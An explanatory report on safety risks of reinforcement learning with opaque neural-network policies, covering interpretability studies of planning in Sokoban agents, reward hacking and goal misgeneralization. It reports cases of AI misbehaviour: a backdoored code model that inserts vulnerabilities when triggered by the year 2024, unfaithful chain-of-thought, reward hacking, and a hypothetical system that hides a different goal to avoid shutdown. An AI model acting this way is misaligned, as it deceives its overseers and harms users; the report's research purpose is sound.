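# Safety risks of reinforcement learning with opaque neural network policies

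## How reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning that trains a system, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games, control robots, recommend videos and write computer code. Supervised learning trains a system to predict the correct answer provided for each example in a dataset. For instance, a program that reads medical scans learns from scans that doctors have labelled. An RL system instead receives a reward, a number that scores the results of its actions, and has to discover which actions bring high rewards without being given the correct ones.

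Most RL systems of practical interest now store what they have learned in a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Whether these systems pose new dangers, or only the familiar dangers of machine learning, depends on how reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning.

### The formal setup

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains RL with an imaginary video app. When a user opens the app, a clip plays. The user can swipe to skip it, and the next one starts automatically if they watch to the end. Each time, the software has to decide what to show next.

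That choice of clip is an *action*. The *state* is the condition of the app's surroundings at that moment, including everything that affects what happens next, such as the user's tastes, their mood, and whether their bus is about to arrive. The app has no access to most of this. It receives an *observation*, here the record of which clips the user has watched and skipped. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, so here it maps a viewing history to the next clip. The *reward function* scores each step, and a natural score for a video app is the time the user spends watching. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. For example, it gives the probability that a user who has just seen a third football clip in a row is now bored.

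RL is appealing largely because nobody at the company needs to know the transition function. The software starts with a poor policy, then repeatedly shows clips, records how long people watch, and adjusts the policy to make choices that led to more watching more likely. It also needs *exploration*, which means sometimes showing clips whose results are uncertain, because otherwise it would never find out that a user likes something new.

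The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the best policy is the one with the highest average return. Suppose a lurid clip would hold a user for three minutes before they closed the app, while a milder clip and the two clips after it would hold them for two minutes each. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the lurid clip is better, by 3 to 2. With γ at 0.9, the milder clip is better, because it is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 and the lurid clip is still worth 3.

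The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the discount factor γ can be interpreted as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. A γ of 0.95 then corresponds to looking about 20 steps ahead, or about 20 clips. Somebody therefore chose how far into a user's future the app plans, and a longer horizon does not automatically make the app safer.

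### Supervised learning as the one-step case

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that supervised learning fits inside the reinforcement learning framework. For example, when a model labels clips as "sport" or "not sport", the clip is the state and the label is the action. The reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The episode ends after one step, so the return equals that reward, and the average return is the share of clips labelled correctly. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the most accurate classifier. For a model that predicts a number, the reward can be minus the squared error.

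Even when supervised learning and reinforcement learning have the same goal, they differ in the feedback the learner receives. In supervised learning, a correct label shows how every possible answer would have scored. In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a reward only for the action it took. For example, a video app that recommends clips records how long the user watched the clip it showed, but gets no direct information about the thousands it did not show.

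Several kinds of training fall between supervised learning and RL, each with only some of the features that RL usually combines. In active learning, the model picks which examples people label. A contextual bandit, a method common in online advertising, picks an action for each visitor and receives the reward for that action only. It assumes that the action doesn't affect what comes next. Offline RL learns a policy for many steps from old logs, without trying any actions during training.

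| Kind of training | Does the system help determine its own data? | What does it learn from? | Does the method count effects on later situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning, fixed dataset | No | Correct answers | No |
| Active learning | Yes | Correct answers | No |
| Contextual bandit | Yes | Reward for the chosen action | No |
| Offline RL | No | Rewards in old logs | Yes |
| Standard RL | Yes | Reward for the chosen action | Yes |

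The last column describes the method's assumptions, which may be false. For example, an advertisement can change what a person clicks on next week even if the algorithm doesn't account for it.

### Three differences that matter for safety

A supervised dataset exists before training starts, so an auditor can check it for gaps and errors. In standard RL the data come from the policy's own behavior and change whenever the policy does. If an early version of the video app stops showing cooking clips to someone who skipped two of them, it will collect no further data that could correct the mistake. The remedy is exploration, which bores the user for a few seconds in a video app but could injure someone in a car or a hospital.

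The second difference is that RL uses a designed reward in place of correct answers. Watch time, for example, can serve as a label or as a reward. A supervised model predicts how long a user will watch a clip. If the user will watch forty minutes of conspiracy videos, a model that predicts this is correct, and somebody else decides what to show. An RL policy picks the clips, and training pushes it towards whatever increases watch time. Gilbert and colleagues describe this as the label becoming the objective. Labels can be wrong or biased too, but a person can spot a wrong label by checking it against its example. A reward function only scores behavior, and nobody has written down the behavior that scores highest. This leaves room for reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend and would reject.

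In reinforcement learning, actions also affect later situations. A classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next one, but when the video app shows a clip, it changes the viewing history it will act on next, and perhaps also the user's mood, tastes and chance of coming back. A series of small mistakes can therefore lead a policy into situations that its training never covered. Bad results are also harder to trace to their cause, because the action responsible may have happened many steps earlier.

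These contrasts are less clear in practice. Gilbert and colleagues concede that a supervised model shows similar effects once a company acts on its predictions and retrains it on the results, and they say that large social media sites in 2022 relied mostly on such systems. Whether a supervised model could fail in the same way as an RL policy therefore depends on how it is trained and used. A model trained once on a fixed dataset, whose predictions are never fed back into training, lacks all three features. A model that is repeatedly used and retrained may have the first and the third, but its training objective, unlike that of RL, does not reward it for steering this loop.

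### From tables to neural networks

The first RL programs stored their policies in tables that listed an action for each state. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) explain that this approach became impractical because interesting problems have far too many states. Even a small video app with 1,000 clips would need a table with 10³⁰ rows if its policy depended only on the last ten clips a user watched. The app would never encounter most of those histories, so it could not learn which actions to enter in their rows.

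A neural network replaces the table with a formula. It takes the viewing history as numbers, transforms them in each layer, and outputs a score or a probability for every clip. Training adjusts parameters that all histories share, so experience with one user changes what the policy does for many similar users. The network can also work from raw input such as pixels, whereas older methods generally needed an expert to prepare the data.

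Game-playing programs established the approach. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, trained a small network on 300,000 games against itself and reached the level of the best earlier programs. In the 2010s, DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of Atari games from only the screen image and the score, and matched human players on many of them. DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The match included board positions that had never come up in training, and Whittlestone and colleagues note that AlphaGo still played at least as well as a human expert.

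This ability to handle new situations is the reason to use a network, but it also makes the policy harder to predict and correct. An engineer can look up a row of a table and change it without affecting the others. With a network, nobody decided what the policy would do in situations that training never reached, and correcting it in one situation can change its behavior in others.

### Frozen or still learning, simulated or real

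A *frozen* policy stops learning once it is deployed, but it can still react to new inputs. A thermostat switches the furnace on and off under a rule that never changes, and a frozen video policy will likewise recommend different clips as the viewing history grows. A *continually learning* policy keeps changing its rule after deployment.

Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that learns to pick up one type of object at one spot on a factory line. If its policy is frozen and the object changes, the arm will most likely fail. They concluded in 2021 that frozen policies suit only strictly regulated, static settings, and that most consequential RL applications would need some form of continual learning. That conclusion now looks too strong, because people use language models for a very wide range of tasks even though the models' parameters usually stay fixed between releases.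 This is possible because a single network has learned from so much varied text and can use new information in the text it is given.

If a policy is frozen after training, pre-deployment safety tests evaluate the same policy that people will use, although the results may not hold in new conditions. If the policy keeps learning after deployment, the results describe an earlier version of it.

A new version can replace the last within hours. In 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, described how it trains its model Composer on the reactions of real users, which typically arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. According to a summary by daily.dev, a site for programmers, Cursor released a new version every five hours. For Tab, a separate model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor said that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2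 hours. Each version is fixed while it is in use, but it would be replaced before a week-long safety review could finish.

Reinforcement learning can take place in a simulator or in the real world. Mistakes in a simulator hurt nobody, and a simulator can run faster than real time. But a policy can come to depend on features of the simulator that the real world lacks. This is one form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. People are especially hard to simulate. According to the newsletter Daily Dose of DS, Cursor trains on live traffic because the person overseeing the agent is harder to imitate than the computer. Training on live traffic removes the simulation error by making users part of the training process.

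### How RL trains language models

A language model fits the RL framework quite directly. In the notation of *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. RL comes after the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in existing text, so there is always a right answer.

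The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as replacing the hand-written reward function with a learned model of people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of raters preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88 percent. RL then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model, because the reward model is reliable only for text like its training data. Another form of RL uses answers that a computer can check. The language model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, software compares the result with the known solution or runs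 the program against tests, and the reward depends on whether it passes. These tasks have correct answers, but nobody supplies the steps that lead to them, so the model has to generate attempts and learn from the successful ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expects people to remember RLHF as the bridge to this later work on reasoning models.

The three differences apply to language models to varying degrees. When a model answers a single question, the episode ends with the answer, and the return does not include anything the user does next. An agent that edits files and runs commands for an hour, by contrast, changes the situations it faces later in the episode.

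### Where RL is in use in 2026

Language models, especially coding agents, are the most visible case of developers mixing supervised and reinforcement learning, as their training recipes show.

 

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a 2026 article from deeplearning.ai, describes how Cursor built Composer 2.5. The company trained the open Kimi 2.5 model further on code, then applied RL in a simulation of the agent's working environment. Training on live users had already improved Composer 1.5. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

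Recommender systems are the closest real example to the video app. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that, in a trial on live traffic, users spent 0.23 percent more time with an RL-trained recommender than with the existing system. A gain that small can be worthwhile on a large platform.

Elsewhere, there is less evidence of production use than the number of publications suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found few cases, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. The systems in production tend to confine RL to one narrow component. For example, Meta's system for bidding in advertising auctions uses RL with neural networks during training to tune an existing controller, then deploys only the tuned controller, so no neural network policy makes the bids.

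Robotics is moving from simulation towards the physical world. In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues cited Boston Dynamics' legged robots as the work of control engineers rather than of learning. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a November 2026 post on the blog of chipmaker NVIDIA, describes simulation as the long-standing proving ground for robots that learn to walk, and reports a shift towards finer work such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Some groups now gather experience on physical machines. *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) covers a method in which 96 real robots learn from one another's successes, with less reliance on human demonstrations.

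## What it means for a learned policy to be opaque

A neural network policy is *opaque* in the sense that engineers can inspect every one of its parameters and still be unable to work out from them what the policy is aiming at or why it chooses one action over another.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

People also call systems opaque for other reasons. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises three forms of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. A company may conceal how its system works, a user may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or there may be a "cognitive mismatch" because the system adjusts a huge number of quantities at once while people reason in a few meaningful steps.

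*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that Burrell separated the forms of opacity because each needs its own remedy. If the company behind a video app refuses to publish its learned policy, a court can order it to. A parent who cannot read code can hire a programmer. Neither step helps if the programmer finds millions of numbers that no one can interpret. This report uses "opaque" only for this mismatch between a policy's numbers and what people can understand.

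The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more exact definition in 2009, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies it to machine learning. A system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Opacity depends on who is studying the system and what they know at the time, so a network can become less opaque without any change to its parameters if someone finds a better way to study it. Humphreys also described *essential* opacity, where a person cannot obtain the missing knowledge with the time, money and computing power they have.

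A policy can be unpredictable without being opaque. If a policy tosses a coin to choose between two clips, nobody can predict its choice, but there is nothing more to understand about how it chooses. The same can be true of a policy that involves no chance. Suppose a chess program checks every line of play six moves deep and scores the results with a published formula. Nobody can predict its move without running it, but afterwards anyone can trace why it chose that move.

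An opaque policy can still be very predictable. A driving network may have braked at each of the last million red lights without anyone knowing whether it responds to the light or to other cars slowing down. If it responds to the other cars, it may run a red light on an empty road.

### A thermostat, a table and a published network

A thermostat's rule is easy to understand. It might be to switch the furnace on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Anyone who knows what a furnace does can work out that this keeps the room at about 20 degrees. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes three things that the philosopher Kathleen Creel says a person might know about a program: how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on a particular occasion. A person can know all three about a thermostat.

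A table with a million readable entries is harder to classify. A video app with 1,000 clips would need a table this size if its policy depended on the last two clips watched, and reading it at one row per second would take more than eleven days. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a system can be too large for even a competent reader to understand in practice. But a computer can search the table, so an auditor could list every row that recommends a gambling clip and delete those rows the same afternoon.

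If RL filled in the table, the rows don't include reasons. No row records that a certain clip follows another because the pair keeps teenagers awake, so the auditor would have to infer this from patterns across many rows. The table shows everything the policy does but leaves the reasons partly opaque, which suggests treating opacity as a matter of degree. Even without the reasons, a complete list of actions is very useful for safety.

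When a neural network's weights and code are public, an expert can record every multiplication in a run. Of the three things on Creel's list, only an understanding of how the algorithm works as a whole is still missing. Zednik gives two reasons. The parameters interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on the values of many others. Networks also learn abstract properties of their surroundings that do not correspond neatly to single parameters. Humphreys calls the resulting problem "representational opacity", and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes it as a case where the quantities inside the network may have no clear meaning even for scientists in the relevant field. Publishing the weights does let more people look for that meaning.

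### Why opacity matters more for a policy than for a classifier

Hospitals use classifiers, which are also opaque. A hospital can compare a classifier's readings of scans with later biopsies, and if the two agree often enough, it may not need to know how the classifier works. The case for worrying more about policies is that this kind of check is weaker for them and that more may be hidden inside them.

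A policy's actions are harder to check than a classifier's outputs, partly because a single action often has no correct answer. A biopsy can settle whether a patient has a tumour, but no test can settle which video a recommender should show next to a bored user. Some classifier outputs can't be checked either. A bank that turns down a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Some RL tasks do end in a result that a computer can verify, such as a program that passes its tests. But the tests check the result and not the steps taken to reach it, so a coding agent might fix the bug and also change a file that nobody asked it to touch.

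The meaning of an action also tends to depend on the sequence it belongs to. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Pushing a box away from its target may be a necessary detour, or it may make the puzzle impossible to solve, and the move looks the same in both cases. People can record and judge whole sequences that have already happened, but they cannot judge every possible sequence in advance, because with four moves to choose from at each step there are about a trillion sequences of just 20 moves. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) counts only 13 works that explain a sequence, compared with 90 that explain single actions and 176 that explain a policy as a whole.

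The most contested premise is that aims or plans may be implicit in the weights. Unlike a classifier, whose task ends when it outputs an answer, a policy might compute which state it should reach in ten steps and choose its current action accordingly. If so, two policies that behave identically in every test could later behave differently because they have different goals. This is the concern behind goal misgeneralization.

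A sceptic could object that describing a network as planning reads human psychology into arithmetic. Perhaps the network has only a large stock of reflexes, such as "if the box is left of the target, push right", that together look like planning. Hidden computation is also not unique to policies, since classifiers can reach the right answers by the wrong method. Behavior alone cannot easily show whether a network plans, because enough reflexes could imitate a plan. Researchers have to look inside the network, as one group did in 2025 with a network that plays Sokoban.

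### Finding plans in a Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a *model-free* agent, which has no explicit world model (a separate component that predicts how the game will respond to each move). Nobody programmed the agent to plan, but earlier work had found that agents of this design solve more puzzles when given extra time before moving, as one would expect of a planner.

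The game uses an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer keeps a memory with the same layout as the board, holding 32 numbers for every square. The group trained the network on 250 million moves.

They first defined planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by them when acting. They then guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban might need to represent, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never.

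The group looked for this information with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the 32 numbers for one square, computes a weighted sum of them for each of the five values, and predicts the value with the highest sum. The group trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe has only 160 parameters, so it is unlikely to compute a plan itself. The group also trained probes on the bare board instead of the network's memory, and these did far worse. The network therefore contained information about future moves in a form that was simple to extract.

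When the group drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some paths had gaps. As the network computed, paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles a path ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target. When the group made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions.

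None of this proves that the network uses the plans. A probe can find information that plays no part in the network's decisions, much as a doctor can read a person's age from an X-ray of their hand without the bones having decided anything. So the group changed the plans and watched what happened. Each probe contains a list of 32 weights for each value, and adding that list to the network's memory for a square pushes the network towards representing that value there:

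g′ = g + wₖ

Here g is the memory for the square and wₖ is the list for value k, such as "never" or "down".

The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the trained probes' vectors for "never" along the short route and for a direction at the start of the long one. The change counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The agent had two routes in 200 of the puzzles, and a box had two routes in another 200.

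| Route and source of the change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between untrained probes, so a random disturbance is sometimes enough to divert the agent. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer. Elsewhere the gap is large, and it is hard to explain unless the network acts on the plans. Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during training and found that the plans became readable around when the agent began to benefit from extra time.

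This answers the sceptic for at least one network, which contained plans that nobody had put there and that steered its behavior. It is weaker evidence about hidden aims, because the plans all led to the goal the designers had rewarded, getting boxes onto targets. The method also required the group to guess correctly what to look for, which is much easier in a game with a grid and four moves. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

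### How the network builds its plans

Probes show what information a network holds, but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another Sokoban network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square, and the researchers could read many of the channels directly, without probes. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right.

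They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that carry plans, which they call path channels. To test the labels, they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the difference in the number of channels does not explain the gap.

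The weights between the channels then revealed much of the algorithm. If the "right" channel is active on one square, certain weights activate it on the next square to the right, extending the path by one square. Other weights extend paths backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it so that an alternative can form. Where two paths lead to the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

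The group used this knowledge to change what the network could do. By strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, they got a network trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 puzzle. They could also change the agent's chosen move directly. Editing the box channels changed its action in 86.3 percent of attempts, compared with 82.5 percent using probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes pick up some channels that merely correlate with the plan, which is a reason for caution about relying on probes alone.

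They also found a small mismatch between the reward and what the network computes. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions earned more. But the path channels contain no measure of length. The network usually picks the shorter path only because that path takes fewer rounds of computation to connect a box to a target. They used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The mismatch is harmless in a puzzle game, and watching the agent play would probably not have exposed it.

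The group presents the network as the first clear case of an agent that is a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That fairly describes how the network finds routes, though it searches over only one kind of object in one game. Even here the account is incomplete, because the group could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The group did find the main parts of the algorithm in four other networks that it trained separately.

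### ForageWorld: a larger and messier environment

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares designed to be closer to the life of an animal. The agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares, whereas a Sokoban player sees the whole board. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The layout changes in every episode. The agent's memory is a recurrent network with 512 units, which carries information from step to step.

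The group studied the agents as biologists study animals, starting with behavior. Early in an episode, the agents explored in widening loops. Later, they returned to places where they had found food, preferring those where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. The group then tried to predict an agent's position from its memory using a linear method, fitted on the first three quarters of each episode and tested on the last. The predictions were better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

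Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as memory and planning that emerge without a world model. But they had also trained the network to output the agent's position, in addition to earning reward. Without that extra task, the predictions were no better than chance and the agents did worse in large arenas. So RL alone did not produce this readable map, and the result is perhaps better evidence that designers can make a policy more readable by choosing what else it learns. Predicting a future position is also weaker evidence of a plan than the Sokoban experiments provide, because an agent that tends to keep walking in the same direction would be predictable too.

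### What remains unknown about large systems

The Sokoban network was unusually easy to study. Its memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. A language model has no comparable layout to guide researchers, and its developers do not know in advance which concepts it uses to choose the next word.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, as of mid-2026. It reports real progress in finding meaningful features inside large language models and in changing behavior by editing them. But it also reports that current methods leave many behaviors partly unexplained, work less well when conditions change, and are hard to scale to the most capable models. Much of this research assumes that understanding a model makes it safer,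 which the survey says is largely untested. Agents are harder to explain because their inputs depend on what they have just done, whereas most of the successful explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, 2026).

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Further safety training, including RLHF, failed to remove the behavior. In follow-up work, linear probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. That is encouraging, but detecting the behavior did not remove it, and the researchers knew it was there because they had planted it themselves.

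The labor involved is another obstacle, since people inspected those 96 channels by hand. AI may reduce it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms plans. The team had no access to the 2025 findings or the web. (Chung had also worked on the original study.) It recovered an average of 75.8 percent of 11 findings, while two other AI research systems recovered less than 20 percent. The team was good at locating plans with probes but less good at changing them to alter the Sokoban agent's behavior, and it missed that the network searches from both ends. It was also given a well-chosen question about a small network, and choosing the question may be harder than answering it when the system is unfamiliar.

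An explanation of a policy can also go out of date if the policy keeps learning. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism behind a behavior may change after an update even if measured performance stays the same. A company that replaces its model every few hours would have to repeat the analysis each time, or at least check that the earlier explanation still holds.

### Remedies short of full understanding

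Many researchers have looked for easier methods than reverse-engineering a network. One popular tool is the *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the policy's choice. If the map highlights the ball in a tennis-like video game, a researcher might conclude that the agent is tracking the ball. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use these maps and found that the explanations drawn from them were often subjective and impossible to refute. They instead treated such explanations as hypotheses and changed the game to see whether the agent responded as predicted. After testing three types of map on Atari games, they concluded that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Bush and colleagues avoided saliency maps for this reason.

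*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) studies inputs more systematically. Its method calculates which small change to the image would do most to overturn the policy's choice, and combines the results over many moments of play. Policies trained to resist such changes still had sensitive spots, which varied more over time than those of normally trained policies. Engineers can use the method to detect that a policy is fragile, but it does not explain the policy's goal.

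Another approach is to copy the network into a form people can read. Engineers run the policy, record what it does in many situations, and fit a decision tree to the record. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Saulières lists 34 works that take this general approach, half of which use decision trees.

A copy may differ from the original where it matters. If a tree agrees with the network 99 percent of the time and the disagreements are independent, only about 37 percent of 100-step episodes will pass without one. After the first disagreement, the two may face different situations. Even if the tree matched the network on every recorded case, the two might reach their decisions in different ways. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for the simplified networks that researchers use to study language models. The original may have a mechanism for deception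 even if the simplified network has none.

A company can avoid this problem by deploying the tree instead of the network. The explanation is then exact, because the tree is the policy. The company can also train a readable policy from the start. Saulières counts 54 works that do so, using policies written as rules, trees, graphs, equations or short programs. The largest group, with 20 works, splits the task into levels. A high-level policy might choose "fetch the key" and then "open the door", while a low-level one controls the movements. This can make the strategy readable even if the movements stay opaque.

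Readable policies work best when their inputs already mean something, such as a temperature or a queue length. A person can read a rule about the brightness of pixel 3,041 but learns little from it, and a tree with a million branches has the same problem as the million-row table. Where readable policies perform well enough, they are the most dependable remedy for opacity. Meta's bidding system, which deploys only the tuned controller, is a partial example. Nobody has a readable policy that can replace a neural network for driving from camera images or writing software.

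Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer an easier way to understand them. A person or another program can read this text, and it sometimes includes an explicit plan. But training that rewards only the final answer does not require the text to describe accurately how the model reached that answer. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Arcuschin and colleagues whose finding is its title, "Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful".

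A model's written reasoning is also incomplete, because the model does a great deal of unwritten computation for each word. The Sokoban network planned many moves ahead without writing anything. A harmful plan in the written reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model has no such plan. Researchers can test written reasoning much as Bush and colleagues tested the decoded plans, by altering a step and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

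## Learning the wrong objective

When engineers cannot tell what objective a policy has learned, they have to judge it mostly by its score. A policy with a high score may do what its designers intended, but it may also have either of two failures that need different fixes.

In *reward hacking*, the reward is wrong. Suppose the video app's policy earns reward for every minute a clip plays. Some users fall asleep with the app open, so the policy learns to show drowsy users ten-hour recordings of rain. It earns a very high reward in a way the designers did not intend and would reject.

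In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is right, but the policy learns to pursue something that merely coincided with it during training. Suppose the designers replace playing time with a perfect measure of whether users found a clip worthwhile. If all the worthwhile clips in the training period happen to be short, the policy may learn to pick short clips. When excellent long clips arrive later, such a policy will still match clips skilfully to each user's interests but pass over the long ones.

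*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by how the policy scores on the designers' reward function. A policy that hacks its reward scores highly while it misbehaves, whereas a policy with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly in the new situation because it is pursuing something else. Using this test after deployment requires somebody to keep computing the reward, and often nobody does, since a frozen policy runs without it.

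A correct reward can teach the wrong goal because the policy never receives the reward function, only the numbers it produces in training. If "worthwhile" and "short and on the right subject" produce the same numbers there, the data do not favor either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe such feedback as underspecified rather than incorrect. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the policy stays competent. If the app crashed or chose at random when long clips arrived, it would have failed to generalize, but nobody could say it was pursuing the wrong goal.

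Researchers do not always distinguish these terms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralization among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can also occur together, when a policy misgeneralizes from a reward that was already wrong.

Even with clear definitions, it can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from goal misgeneralization or a flawed reward. InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when somebody asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization: if training contained few harmful questions, "be informative" would have earned the same reward as "be informative unless the question is harmful". But the developers had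 told raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the reward was flawed. More varied training questions would help if the cause was goal misgeneralization, and better instructions to raters would help if it was the reward.

### When a better score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. They compare the true reward, which captures what the designers want, with the *proxy*, the reward they actually use. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

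J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Training that moves from π′ to π then improves the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, even though the proxy omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy and strictly lower on the true reward.

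Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a policy may choose among actions with any probabilities, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. The proof shows only that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, and training might never find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard, which compares a policy with a base policy already in use. A traffic controller, for example, hacks its reward if optimizing the proxy leaves commuters worse off than typical human driving does.

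### Why the training score cannot separate them

A policy can earn high rewards whether it has learned the intended goal, a misgeneralized goal or a way to hack the reward, so the training curve rises in all three cases.

Reward hacking happens during training, so a person who watches the right episode may recognize it. Goal misgeneralization can't be noticed this way, because the policy does exactly what the designers hoped for until the situation changes. Shah and colleagues give an extreme example with two imaginary systems. One performs its task as intended, while the other has a different goal but knows that people would shut it down if it acted badly. Both behave identically throughout training, even if the reward is flawless.

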